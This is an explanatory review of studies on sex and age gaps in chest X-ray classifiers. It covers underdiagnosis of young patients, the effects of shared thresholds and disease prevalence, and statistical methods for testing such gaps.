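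The team tested all four models on 38,240 other CheXpert images and set each threshold to give an overall false positive rate of 20%. They also resampled the test images to even out age, race and the prevalence of each disease across groups. A sex gap in their results is therefore unlikely to come from, for example, the women in the test set being older than the men.

The supplementary tables of Glocker and colleagues give sensitivity by sex for four labels. The gaps, in percentage points, are women minus men:

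| Label | DenseNet-121 | Foundation, single layer | Foundation, three hidden layers | Foundation, five hidden layers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No Finding | −4 | −6 | −9 | −8 |
| Pleural effusion | +2 | +5 | +1 | +3 |
| Cardiomegaly | −4 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Pneumothorax | −1 | −3 | −8 | −5 |

The average size of the gap is 2.8 points for the DenseNet and between 3.5 and 4.8 points for the foundation model. Much of the increase comes from "No Finding". On the three diseases alone, the averages are 2.3 points for the DenseNet and 2.7 to 3.3 for the foundation model. For cardiomegaly, the foundation model has the smaller gap.

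The paper's abstract highlights a drop of 6.8% to 7.8% for women on "No Finding". This is how far Youden's J (sensitivity minus the false positive rate) for women falls below the average of all the groups. With three hidden layers, for instance, J is 0.54 for women, 7.8% below the average of 0.586. The same calculation gives a drop of about 3% for the DenseNet.

This drop comes mostly from healthy women whom the model wrongly flagged as sick, so it does not mean that the model misses more disease in women. The model called sick patients healthy at almost the same rate in both sexes, 20% or 21% for women and 19% or 20% for men.

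Pneumothorax is the clearest example of a disease missed more often in women. The foundation model detected 64% to 67% of the women's cases and 70% to 72% of the men's. The test set had 1,507 images of women with pneumothorax and 2,075 of men, so the difference has a margin of error of about 3 points. The gaps of 5 and 8 points are outside that margin, but the 3-point gap is not. The AUROC differed by at most 0.01 between the sexes.

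Switching from the DenseNet to the foundation model also reduced sensitivity in both sexes by more than most of these gaps. For pneumothorax, sensitivity fell by 10 to 13 points in women and 6 to 8 in men, from 77% and 78% with the DenseNet. For cardiomegaly, it fell by 8 to 10 points in women and 13 to 15 in men. A hospital that looked only at the sex gap would prefer the foundation model for cardiomegaly, even though that model missed more cases in both women and men.

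Glocker and colleagues suggest that the frozen features partly explain these results. Training the whole network on local images can override patterns learned from the earlier data, but training only the last layers leaves those patterns in place. The team studied only one foundation model and didn't have enough information about its training images to trace the source of the differences. They also reported no results by age group.

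### A model that learned from reports

Yang and colleagues studied CheXzero, a vision-language model. Its developers trained it to match X-rays with radiologists' reports from MIMIC-CXR, without any disease labels. To test for pneumonia, a user gives the model an X-ray and the sentences "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia", and the model calculates which sentence fits the image better.

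The team compared this model with three radiologists on the 666 images of CheXpert's expert-labelled test set. The model ranked the images well, with AUROCs of 0.917 for enlarged cardiomediastinum, 0.938 for pleural effusion and 0.919 for lung opacity. But its rate of missed disease differed more than the radiologists' did, both between women and men and between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80.

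Radiologists read the same images, so they should show a similar gap if a group's X-rays are simply harder to read. The reported p-values make the evidence from this comparison look stronger than it is. For enlarged cardiomediastinum, the p-value for the sex comparison is about 10⁻¹³¹. A value that small probably comes from comparing the 1,000 random resamples that the team drew from the same 666 images, and drawing more resamples would make it even smaller without adding any patients. If the ages are distributed as in the rest of CheXpert, only about 90 of the images are of patients aged 18 to 40, and fewer show any one disease. Yang and colleagues also averaged the three radiologists' results, which removes some of the chance error that a single model's results still contain.

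The larger datasets give stronger evidence of the age gap. In MIMIC-CXR, the model wrongly labelled sick women aged 18 to 40 as healthy about 20 percentage points more often than sick women over 80. The team also tested the model on 39,053 physician-labelled PadChest images, using the 48 findings that had over 100 images each and that the model detected reasonably well. The rate of missed findings differed by more than 5 points between women and men for 31 of the 48 findings, and by more than 20 points between the 18-to-40 and over-80 groups for 45.

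Some of the most extreme gaps come from very few patients. The age gap for tracheostomy tubes was 100 points, but only 163 images showed a tube. Patients aged 18 to 40 account for 9% of PadChest, so about 14 of those images would come from them if tubes were equally common at all ages. Still, small samples are unlikely to explain why 45 of 48 findings had gaps above 20 points.

Yang and colleagues also compared CheXzero with a conventionally trained DenseNet. CheXzero had smaller gaps on MIMIC-CXR, but the DenseNet generally had smaller gaps on the four other datasets, including CheXpert. So a foundation model doesn't always have larger gaps than an ordinary network, and the result may depend on whether the test images come from the same hospital as the training images. *Risk of Bias* doesn't separate the effect of the model type from the effect of where the training images came from, because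 its foundation model learned most of its features from Indian X-rays while its DenseNet learned from Stanford's.

A model can also perform worse for all patients at another hospital. The DenseNet-161 that Rafferty and Rajan trained on CheXpert had an AUROC of 0.848 at Stanford but only 0.561 on MIMIC-CXR. Its average sensitivity rose to 93% on MIMIC-CXR, but only because it also marked 76% of the images without the label as positive.

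### Different ways of adapting the same model

The choice of classifier attached to a foundation model might affect the gaps. In August 2026, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues tested three options in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*. They kept Rad-DINO, a chest X-ray foundation model, fixed and trained the attached classifiers on MIMIC-CXR.

The simplest version predicted directly from the 768 numbers Rad-DINO uses to summarize an image. The second first passed these numbers through an extra layer. The third used attention pooling, in which the classifier learns which parts of the image to weight most and draws on four layers of the network instead of only the last. It has about 37.8 million trainable parameters, compared with 0.6 million for the second.

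Attention pooling had the highest AUROC on all eight labels. Compared with the simplest version, it raised the AUROC from 0.791 to 0.855 for pneumonia and from 0.908 to 0.944 for pleural effusion. But the differences between groups shrank for some findings and grew for others, and the most extreme were by race and X-ray view, not sex. Gupta and colleagues didn't compare age groups or measure sensitivity at a fixed threshold.

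All three versions retained nearly complete information about the patient's sex, which a simple classifier could recover with an AUROC of 0.989 or more. A model can therefore keep this information while its gap in diagnosis grows, shrinks or stays the same, depending on the disease.

Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six vision-language models on 8,950 MIMIC-CXR images and found larger gaps in AUROC between age groups than between the sexes. They warn that patients aged 18 to 25 had few positive images.

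*Demographic Bias in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, by Chavoshi, Li and colleagues, used far more data, with three foundation models sorting 1.3 million X-rays into normal and abnormal. The gaps were largest between age groups. How often the models called an abnormal image normal differed by up to 27.8 percentage points, and how often they made the opposite error differed by up to 29.8 points. As in *CheXclusion*, the age gaps may be larger partly because the study compared several age groups but only two sexes. Small samples are a less likely explanation with this many images.

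The third study, *Multi Anatomy X-Ray Foundation Model* (2025), trained classifiers on one sex or age group in CheXpert and tested them on others. Most of the models showed some bias. DINOv2, a general image model, had no significant gaps between groups, but it also had the lowest median score.

### The results side by side

| Study | Training data | Test data | Metric | Sex result | Age result |
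|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CheXclusion* | CheXpert | CheXpert, 22,274 images | Sensitivity | Average gap 6.2 points, in either direction | Average 27 points between highest and lowest of five bands |
| Rafferty and Rajan | CheXpert, PA views | CheXpert, about 1,420 PA views | Sensitivity | Women 78%, men 75% | Under 40: 78%; 40–64: 91%; 65 and over: 79% |
| Rafferty and Rajan | As above | As above | AUROC | Women 0.798, men 0.853 | Under 40: 0.597; 40–64: 0.883; 65 and over: 0.746 |
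| Glocker and colleagues, DenseNet | CheXpert | CheXpert, 38,240 images, resampled | Sensitivity, three diseases | Women from 4 points lower to 2 higher | Not reported |
| Glocker and colleagues, foundation model | Indian and US X-rays, then CheXpert | As above | Sensitivity, three diseases | Women from 8 points lower to 5 higher | Not reported |
| Yang and colleagues | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert, 666 images | Rate of missed disease | Larger gap than radiologists | Larger gap than radiologists |
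| Yang and colleagues | MIMIC-CXR | PadChest, 39,053 images | Rate of missed findings | Over 5 points on 31 of 48 findings | Over 20 points on 45 of 48 findings |
| Gupta and colleagues | MIMIC-CXR, on Rad-DINO features | MIMIC-CXR | AUROC | No consistent change between versions | Not tested |

Only the two rows from *Risk of Bias* are directly comparable, because both models were tested on the same images with the same threshold rule. The two rows from Yang and colleagues share a model and metric but differ in hospital and finding.

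The sensitivity gaps in *CheXclusion* and Rafferty and Rajan's 2025 audit aren't directly comparable. Both studies used CheXpert and chose thresholds by F1, but they averaged the results differently. *CheXclusion* averaged the gaps without regard to their direction, whereas Rafferty and Rajan averaged each group's sensitivity over the labels first, so opposite gaps cancelled out. This alone could make their gaps smaller (3 points for sex and 13 for age, against 6.2 and 27 in *CheXclusion*), even if the two models behaved the same way. The AUROC figures aren't comparable with any of the sensitivities.

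### Commercial products

Studies of commercial chest X-ray software can be too small to compare sensitivity by sex or age. *A comparison of CXR-CAD software to radiologists in identifying COVID-19* tested two products on about 670 X-rays from Malawi and Zambia. It gives AUROCs by age and gender, but the groups were so small that the margins of error were wide and no trend was significant. A larger validation, *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, covered 940 patients, 44% of them women. Only 21 examinations showed a pneumothorax, which would leave roughly ten cases of each sex to compare.

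## Are women and younger patients wrongly called healthy more often?

Classifiers trained on CheXpert wrongly call younger patients healthy more often than older ones, probably by a wide margin. The evidence for women is much weaker. A 2021 study found a slightly higher rate in women than in men, but a larger test in 2023 found a rate of 20% in both sexes. Critics of the 2021 study accepted that its models' results differed between young and old patients but disputed the cause. The "No Finding" label is several times as common in young patients as in old ones, which alone could make a model more likely to call young patients healthy.

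### The 2021 study

For *Underdiagnosis bias*, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reused their CheXpert networks from *CheXclusion*, with the same test images and one F1 threshold for all patients, but looked only at the "No Finding" label. They were concerned with triage, where software sorts patients by urgency and those it clears wait longest. They argue that confusing one disease with another does less harm because the patient still sees a clinician who can notice the mistake.

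They compared two error rates between groups, underdiagnosis (sick patients called healthy) and overdiagnosis (healthy patients not cleared). These were the groups at the extremes:

| | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | NIH | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest underdiagnosis, by sex | Women | Women | Men | Women |
| Highest underdiagnosis, by age | 20–40 | 0–20 | Over 80 | 0–20 |
| Highest underdiagnosis among women, by age | 20–40 | 0–20 | 0–20 | 0–20 |
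| Lowest overdiagnosis, by sex | Women | Women | Men | Women |
| Lowest overdiagnosis, by age | 20–40 | 0–20 | 0–20 | 0–20 |

The table ranks the groups but doesn't show how much their rates differ. For CheXpert, the supplement to *Medical Imaging Algorithms Exacerbate Biases in Underdiagnosis*, an earlier version of the study by Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues, describes the women's rate as only "slightly higher" than the men's. If about 20% of sick patients were called healthy, the difference between the sexes would have a margin of error of a little over one percentage point on this test set, so a slight gap could be due to chance.

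*CheXclusion* had already reported that the share of healthy patients these networks correctly called healthy differed by 60 percentage points between the best and worst age groups. The 2021 table shows that the best group was patients aged 20 to 40. A model that calls healthy young people healthy so much more often will usually call a larger share of sick young people healthy too.

NIH is the exception, with the highest underdiagnosis rates in men and in patients over 80. The result for the over-80s is based on very few images. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues count 37 "No Finding" images from this group in the test set. If the group makes up 1% of the test set, as it does of the whole collection, only about 27 of its test images show a disease, and the margin of error for its underdiagnosis rate would be 15 percentage points or more. The NIH hospital also admits only patients with illnesses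 its institutes are studying, and the dataset's "No Finding" label rules out a different list of diseases.

The study also reports that patients in two disadvantaged groups at once, such as young women, often had higher rates than either group as a whole. For CheXpert, this is less informative than it seems, because when a group's rate varies with age, at least one age band must be above the group's average. Showing that being female adds to the risk from being young would require comparing women aged 20 to 40 with men of the same age, but the study's table compares women only with other women.

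### What opposite errors can show

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that the two error rates moved in opposite directions. They argue that this doesn't fit the explanation that a model does worse on some patients simply because their images are harder to read.

The study found that, in some groups, the model called more sick patients healthy but fewer healthy patients sick. For example, if both error rates were normally 20%, they might be 30% and 10% in such a group. The model was therefore leaning towards "healthy" for these patients, whereas blurred X-rays might have raised both rates. The researchers call this pattern selective underdiagnosis, and they found it in all their datasets, apart from the youngest and oldest NIH patients.

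The argument rules out pure noise, but it doesn't explain why the model favors "No Finding" for some groups. Any cause that raises "No Finding" scores for a group's sick and healthy patients alike will produce the same pattern, because more of both will pass the threshold.

The kind of disease also matters. In an analysis by race and sex, the patients whom the model wrongly called healthy were more likely than other sick patients to have a lung lesion and less likely to have a pleural effusion. If young patients' diseases are fainter on an X-ray, or if older patients more often have several findings at once, a model would miss more sick young people even if it read every image equally well. The mix of diseases does vary with age. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, a 2022 study of methods for reducing such gaps, reports a pneumothorax in 12.5% of CheXpert images from patients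 aged 18 to 40 and 5.0% of those from patients over 80.

### Three kinds of shift

In 2022 *Nature Medicine*, which had published the study, printed two letters criticizing it. In one, *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argue that patient groups in these datasets can differ in three ways, and that the study's design can't distinguish among these three.

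Population shift means that the groups differ in characteristics such as age, and prevalence shift means that they have a disease at different rates. In both cases the same signs on an X-ray still mean the same disease in everyone, so researchers who know how the groups differ can correct for those differences by reweighting the training data, resampling the test images or adjusting the thresholds.

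Annotation shift means that labels are wrong more often in one group. If radiologists overlook disease in women that they would report in men, the same faint shadow is labeled as disease in a man and "No Finding" in a woman. A model trained on these labels learns a different rule for each sex. Reweighting cannot fix this, and the most effective remedy, perhaps the only one, is to have experts relabel the images.

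Bernhardt and colleagues see clear signs of the first two shifts in CheXpert. Among women over 40, between 7% and 9% of images have the "No Finding" label, depending on the patient's race. Among women under 40, between 14% and 21% do. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) gives the figures for both sexes together, in narrower age bands:

| Share of images with "No Finding" | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR |
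|---|---:|---:|
| Men | 9.9% | 37.1% |
| Women | 10.2% | 42.6% |
| 18–40 | 20.5% | 63.4% |
| 40–60 | 12.4% | 45.5% |
| 60–80 | 7.0% | 31.9% |
| Over 80 | 3.7% | 22.9% |

Networks can estimate a patient's age from a chest X-ray. A much larger share of young patients' training images are labelled healthy, so training raises the "No Finding" score of an ambiguous image from a young patient. With one threshold for all patients, more young patients are then classified as healthy. This means that more of the sick ones are missed and fewer of the healthy ones are wrongly flagged, which is the pattern the 2021 study took as the sign of selective underdiagnosis. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* also attributes gaps of this kind to the shared threshold.

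This explanation fits the age gap well. In CheXpert, "No Finding" is more than five times as common among patients aged 18 to 40 as among those over 80, and the 20-to-40 group had the highest underdiagnosis rate. If the explanation is right, there should be almost no gap between the sexes in CheXpert, where their shares of "No Finding" differ by a third of a percentage point, and a larger one in MIMIC-CXR, where women have the label 5.5 percentage points more often than men.

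Prevalence may not be the whole cause. Bernhardt and colleagues write only that the shifts "will contribute" to the higher rates in young patients, and their letter reports no experiment measuring how much they contribute.

### When the test labels share the fault

Bernhardt and colleagues also object to the random split, which gives the test labels the same systematic errors as the training labels. They conclude that such a test can make an unfair model look fair, or the reverse.

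Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men are ill, and radiologists missed the disease in 100 of the women and none of the men. Those 100 women are labeled "No Finding". A model that copies the radiologists exactly will also call them healthy. Because the test labels contain the same errors, the model's measured underdiagnosis rate is zero for both sexes, although it misses one in ten sick women. A perfect model would flag all 1,000 women, but 100 of them would count as false positives, so it would seem to treat women worse than men.

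In this example, though, the perfect model seems to *over*diagnose women. The 2021 study found the reverse in CheXpert, where women and patients aged 20 to 40 had the highest underdiagnosis rates and the lowest overdiagnosis rates. A fair model tested on labels that miss disease in these groups would not produce that result. The other half of the argument is more serious, because it means the real gaps could be larger than the measured ones.

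Wrong labels could still have caused the measured gap indirectly. If radiologists report only half of the faint abnormalities in one group, training will raise the "No Finding" scores for all faint abnormalities in that group. The model may then call patients healthy even when the radiologist reported an abnormality, and the test counts these patients as underdiagnosed. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues meant something like this by "bias amplification". They pointed out that their labels come from clinical records and may contain clinicians' bias, to which the model then adds its own.

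Bernhardt and colleagues find a contradiction in this account. Reading the gap as a true rate of missed disease requires assuming that the test labels are largely correct in every group. But the training and test sets were split at random from the same data, so the training labels must be largely correct too, and the model can't have learned to underdiagnose from faulty labels. This argument holds for faulty labels, but a model trained on perfectly correct labels can still lean towards predicting "healthy" in a group that is healthy more often. They also say that they are not suggesting the models are fair.

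It adds that the report labeller's "No Finding" label agreed only moderately with radiologists' readings, which makes results for small groups especially unreliable. Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023) raise the same concern about test labels in general in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*. They write that a systematic error shared by the training and test labels cannot be detected from the data alone, and that equal scores on a test with such errors are neither necessary nor sufficient for a fair model.

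### Age as a confounder, and the authors' reply

Mukherjee, Shen and colleagues wrote the second letter, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (2022). A confounding factor differs between two groups and also affects the result, so it creates or hides a gap. *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023), a study of the sex gap, names age and the distribution of diseases as the factors at issue in the responses to the 2021 study.

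Petersen and colleagues cite the letter and give an example. If a model does badly on elderly patients, and a larger share of the women than of the men are elderly, a comparison by sex will show worse results for women even though the cause is age.

Younger patients have the higher underdiagnosis rate in CheXpert, so a gap between women and men could arise if more of the sick women are young. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model calls 40% of sick patients under 40 healthy and 15% of older ones, with no difference between women and men of the same age. If 18% of the sick women but only 12% of the sick men are under 40, the overall rate is 19.5% for women and 18% for men. That 1.5-point gap could fairly be called "slightly higher", yet it would come entirely from age. The table of worst-off groups can't rule this out because it doesn't compare women with men of the same age.

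Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues replied to both letters in the same journal. *Diagnosis*, a news item in the magazine *The Pathologist* (Lee, 2022), reports that they agreed with several criticisms, including those about prevalence shift, training on biased data and the use of a report labeller for "No Finding". They maintained that the datasets contain biases that developers must deal with before hospitals use such models.

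The two sides are therefore closer than the titles of their papers suggest. The 2021 study warned that the report labeller might work less well for some groups and acknowledged that disease rates differ between groups. It argued that a model should still have equal underdiagnosis rates across groups, because a sick patient wrongly sent to the back of the queue is harmed whatever the reason. Bernhardt and colleagues grant that the cause may make no difference to the patient, but they want to know it because it determines the remedy. New thresholds can offset a difference in prevalence but can't correct a wrong label.

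### Resampling the test images

A year after their letter, the same three researchers and a colleague tested part of the argument. In *Algorithmic encoding*, Glocker and colleagues ran their CheXpert-trained DenseNet-121 on the original test images and then on a resampled set. They drew the resampled set at random, allowing repeats, but controlled the draw so that White, Asian and Black patients appeared in equal numbers, with similar ages and similar rates of disease.

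The results by sex were as follows:

| | Women, original | Women, resampled | Men, original | Men, resampled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **"No Finding"** | | | | |
| Sick patients called healthy | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Healthy patients cleared | 79% | 78% | 79% | 82% |
| AUROC | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| **Pleural effusion** | | | | |
| Sensitivity | 76% | 78% | 77% | 76% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

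The first row shows that women and men had the same underdiagnosis rate before any resampling, even though the threshold rule fixed only the overall rate, at 20%. With roughly 14,500 images of sick women and 20,000 of sick men, a gap of much more than one point would probably have shown. So there was no sex gap for resampling to remove.

After resampling, the model correctly labelled a smaller share of healthy women than of healthy men as healthy, so it overdiagnosed women more often. This gap is less certain than the published confidence intervals suggest, because resampling repeated images without adding patients, and the intervals treated the copies as new evidence. For healthy Black patients, for example, repeating the same 312 images shrank the interval from 80–88% to 80–82%.

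The resampling also didn't match women with men, only the racial groups with one another. It raised Black patients' share of the images from 7% to a third. Since nearly half of their images are of women, this changed the makeup of both the female and male groups, which may still differ in age.

Resampling worked best for the gap it was designed to study, the one between Black and White patients. The model called 23% of sick Black patients and 20% of sick White patients healthy on the original images, and 20% of both groups on the resampled images. Glocker and colleagues conclude that the earlier gaps on "No Finding" came mainly from differences between the groups in the test set, not from bias in the model.

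The underdiagnosis rate counts only sick patients, so adding or removing healthy ones can't change it while the threshold stays the same. The drop from 23% to 20% must therefore come mostly from a change in which sick patients the test included. Black patients in CheXpert are five to eight years younger on average than the others, and matching the ages gave more weight to the older ones. If that closed the gap between the races, the gap was largely one between young and old. The model still called more of the young patients healthy, but the resampling spread them evenly across the races.

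Glocker and colleagues also tested each model on images from the other hospital. In MIMIC-CXR, models trained on either MIMIC-CXR or CheXpert called 21% of sick women and 19% of sick men healthy. The gaps depended mostly on the test images, which is again evidence against a fault learned from one particular training set. But the two datasets share a report labeller, and in both "No Finding" is much more common among the young, so this test can't rule out a fault common to both.

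### What this leaves of the two claims

CheXpert offers little evidence that women are wrongly called healthy more often than men. The 2021 gap was slight, could have come from differences in age, and didn't recur in the larger test. MIMIC-CXR does show a gap of about two points, which persisted after the resampling. Women in that dataset have "No Finding" more often than men, so prevalence may explain the gap, but nobody has tested this by matching the sexes on age and disease.

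The claim about younger patients is much better supported as a description of what the models do. Yang and colleagues found a similar age gap in MIMIC-CXR with a model that had learned from written reports instead of "No Finding" labels. Prevalence is the most likely main cause, since it predicts both the direction of the gap and why the two error rates move in opposite directions. But Glocker and colleagues reported no results by age group, and the letters contain no new measurements. To settle the matter, researchers would have to compare young and old patients who have the same disease at a similar stage, using labels from experts who looked at the images.

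Whether the gap is unfair to younger patients depends partly on which error one counts. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also measured how many of the patients labeled "No Finding" by the model were actually ill. On this measure the gap was reversed, and younger patients and women generally had lower error rates than older patients and men.

A model can wrongly call sick young patients healthy more often than sick old ones, even though the young patients it calls healthy are more likely to be well. In CheXpert, about 205 of every 1,000 images of patients aged 18 to 40 are of healthy patients, compared with 37 of every 1,000 for patients over 80. Suppose a model calls 95% of the healthy young patients and 40% of the sick ones healthy. Of the 513 young patients it calls healthy, 318 (62%) are sick. Suppose it also calls half of the healthy patients over 80 healthy, along with 10% of the sick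 ones, a quarter of the rate for young patients. Of the roughly 115 older patients it calls healthy, 96 (84%) are sick.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues cite a mathematical result showing that when two groups have a disease at different rates, only a perfect model can have the same underdiagnosis rate, overdiagnosis rate and reliability of a "healthy" result for both. They chose the underdiagnosis rate because the main danger in triage is that a sick patient waits too long. A doctor deciding whether to trust a "No Finding" result would care more about its reliability, and would have more reason to doubt it in an 85-year-old than in a 30-year-old.

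## Can sensitivity differ when the model ranks both groups equally well?

A model can rank the X-rays of two groups equally well and still miss more disease in one of them, because a shared decision threshold is stricter for a group whose scores are lower overall. This explanation fits most of what researchers have found about sex on CheXpert. In a 2026 comparison of 117 models, none had a significant sex difference in AUROC on CheXpert, but 55 had one in the false positive rate. The shared threshold explains less about age, because more than half of those models also ranked images better in some age groups than in others.

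### One threshold, two kinds of gap

Suppose a model's scores in group A follow two normal (bell-shaped) curves, one for images without the disease and one for images with it. The averages are 0 and 1.5, and each curve has a standard deviation of 1. In group B, both averages are 0.3 lower. In group C, only the average for images with the disease is lower. The threshold is 0.66 for all three groups.

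| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average score without the disease | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Average score with the disease | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| **AUROC** | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| **Sensitivity** | 80% | 71% | 71% |
| **False positive rate** | 25% | 17% | 25% |

AUROC depends only on how the scores of sick patients compare with those of healthy patients. If we pick one image with the disease and one without from group A, the first scores higher by 1.5 on average, with a standard deviation of √2. The chance that the image with the disease scores higher is therefore Φ(1.5/√2) = 0.86, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Lowering every score in group B by 0.3 doesn't change the differences between scores within that group, so its AUROC stays the same. But it moves some images, both with and without the disease, from just above the threshold to below it, so the model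 misses more cases and raises fewer false alarms in group B.

Group C has the same sensitivity as group B, but in group C the cause is that the model is worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones. A threshold of 0.36 would give group B exactly the same error rates as group A. In group C, the same threshold would raise sensitivity to 80% but also the false positive rate to 36%. An audit that reports only sensitivity doesn't distinguish these two situations.

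The size of the gap also depends on the threshold. With the same 0.3 shift, sensitivity would be 98% in group A and 96% in group B at a threshold of −0.5, but 50% and 38% at a threshold of 1.5. Two audits of the same model could therefore report gaps of 2 and 12 points.

Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, studied rare findings in VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese dataset, and found that the miss rate can change a lot while ranking hardly changes. After they adjusted the training weights and the thresholds, the share of cases missed in the worse-off sex fell from 70.5% to 15.7%. Mean average precision, a measure of ranking, rose only from 0.611 to 0.635.

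An experiment that Glocker and colleagues ran on CheXpert for another purpose produced a shift between the sexes. In *Algorithmic encoding*, their ordinary DenseNet-121 classified 20% of sick patients as healthy in both sexes. A second one, trained to predict the patient's sex and race along with the 14 labels, classified 23% of sick women and 18% of sick men as healthy, but it also correctly classified more of the healthy women (82%) than of the healthy men (76%).

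The AUROC was almost the same for women (0.86) and men (0.87). If the scores follow normal curves, women's "No Finding" scores were about 0.2 standard deviations higher than men's. The network also flagged pleural effusion less often in women, both when it was present (sensitivity of 75%, versus 78% in men) and when it was absent (false positive rate of 18%, versus 21%). These results come from a single network, and another training run might have produced a smaller or opposite shift.

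### How a difference in prevalence can shift the scores

A well-trained model's score approximates the probability of disease. That probability depends on what the image shows and on how common the disease is among similar patients. Bayes' rule adds the two together:

log odds of disease = evidence from the image + log odds of disease in the patient's group

Suppose that 20% of group A and 14% of group B have a disease that looks the same on X-rays in both groups. Signs that imply an 18% chance of disease in group A then imply only a 12% chance in group B. If the threshold is 18%, the model flags a patient with these signs in group A but not in group B. This difference in prevalence is enough to produce the shift of about 0.3 in the example above.

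The model can make this adjustment only if its input contains information about the patient's group. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, analysed the case where a disease looks the same in every group but is more common in some. A model with no information about the group then has the same sensitivity and false positive rate in every group, regardless of its accuracy. These rates generally differ between groups for the best possible model that has this information.

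Removing sex from the model's inputs doesn't prevent this if the image reveals it. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) explains why by splitting the prediction into one part for each group:

P(disease | image) = sum over groups of P(disease | image, group) × P(group | image)

If the image leaves no doubt about the group, only that group's part remains, and the model can in effect use a separate rule for each group. For the X-ray above, a model that can identify the patient's group as B with certainty would give a 12% chance of disease, while one that cannot tell the groups apart would give about 15% if the groups were equally large.

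The primer reports AUROCs from 0.642 to 0.986 for classifiers that predict patients' groups from various kinds of medical images. Sex on CheXpert is near the top of that range. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) predicted it from the features of ordinary disease models with an AUROC of 0.98.

They also created a large prevalence difference by removing half of the women's positive images from CheXpert, once for edema and once for cardiomegaly. The error rates of models trained and tested on these altered datasets differed between the sexes by 10 points for edema and 9 points for cardiomegaly. Yet the models estimated the average risk about equally well in both sexes, to within one percentage point. Pfohl and colleagues' analysis predicts this combination, although part of the gap may have existed before the images were removed.

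Prevalence could have a much larger effect on the age gap, since "No Finding" is over five times as common in CheXpert patients aged 18 to 40 as in those over 80. Suppose a model could tell these two age groups apart perfectly and separated healthy from sick patients as well as in the example. If it labeled 80% of healthy young patients "No Finding", it would give that label to only 33% of healthy old patients. It would also give it to 25% of sick young patients and 3% of sick old ones. The 47-point difference among healthy patients is not far from the 60-point gap that *CheXclusion* reported for this label.

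Some researchers don't regard such gaps as evidence of unfairness. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that they reflect how risk is distributed in each group more than the quality of the decisions. A single threshold applies the same standard to everyone but usually produces different error rates across groups. To equalise them in the example, a hospital would have to flag patients in group B at a 12% risk but patients in group A only at 18%. Pfohl and colleagues add that giving a model the patient's group generally improves its predictions, even though this often raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, or the reverse.

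This defence fails if a disease seems rarer in women only because doctors overlooked it.

### A test of 117 models

Most of the evidence for such shifts used to come from single networks. For instance, Sutariya and Petersen (2025) found that one DenseNet-121 trained on MIMIC-CXR had different error rates but similar AUROCs between racial groups. They reported this in *meval*, a paper on software for comparing patient groups. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, by Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, examined whether the pattern holds more widely.

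The team used nine public encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features. Three were trained on medical images and six on general ones. On top of each encoder, the team trained a simple classifier for each of 13 findings, which did not include "No Finding", for a total of 117 models. The training images came from several hospitals, so the models were not trained only on CheXpert.

For each model, the researchers chose the threshold that detected 80% of the positive images in a validation set, and used it for every patient group and hospital. The CheXpert test set had 29,318 frontal images from 9,810 patients. The researchers left out images with an uncertain label for the finding and treated unmentioned findings as absent.

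### The gap expected by chance

Even if a model's true sensitivity is the same in every group, chance alone produces a gap between the highest and lowest measured sensitivities. With a true sensitivity of 80% and 100 independent cases per group, this gap averages about 4.5 percentage points for two groups and 8 for four.

Researchers often measure chance variation by drawing new samples from the test data, but Lum and colleagues showed that in a simple version of this method, each new sample adds random variation to what is already in the data. As a result, the resampled gaps are too large, and confidence intervals based on them often miss the true gap.

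Lotfinia and colleagues correct for this by comparing each group with its own original result. Suppose the model detects 71% of cases in women and 80% in men, a gap of 9 points. Drawing a new sample of patients from the test set, with repeats allowed, gives sensitivities of 73% and 79%. Women are now 2 points above their original result and men 1 point below theirs, so chance has narrowed the gap by 3 points.

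The computer repeats this 1,000 times. The average movement is the gap expected by chance, and the p-value shows how often chance produces a movement as large as the observed gap:

p = (1 + number of draws with a movement at least as large as the observed gap) / (1 + number of draws)

If four of the 1,000 draws reach 9 points, p is 5/1,001, or about 0.005. The team then corrected the p-values for the many models tested.

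Chance alone can produce a gap about as large as the one observed. When the team compared the AUROCs of three racial groups in CheXpert, the median gap was 0.034, and the median gap expected by chance was 0.033. Without the chance figure, a reader could mistake the observed gap for a small but real disadvantage for one group.

### Why repeated X-rays matter

When the computer samples a patient, it includes all of that patient's images, because images of the same person are alike. If a patient has twenty X-rays and the model mistakes an old scar for a lung lesion in one, it may make the same mistake in all of them. A test that treats the images as independent would count this as twenty pieces of evidence, when it is closer to one.

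To measure the effect, Lotfinia and colleagues randomly reassigned the racial groups among patients, so that any remaining differences were due to chance. They did this 100 times for two of the encoders and all 13 findings. A sound test should find a significant difference in about 5% of cases. These were the shares of tests with a p-value below 0.05:

| | Resampling patients | Treating images as independent |
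|---|---:|---:|
| AUROC | 6.2% | 13.3% |
| Sensitivity | 6.5% | 20.7% |
| False positive rate | 5.2% | 52.0% |

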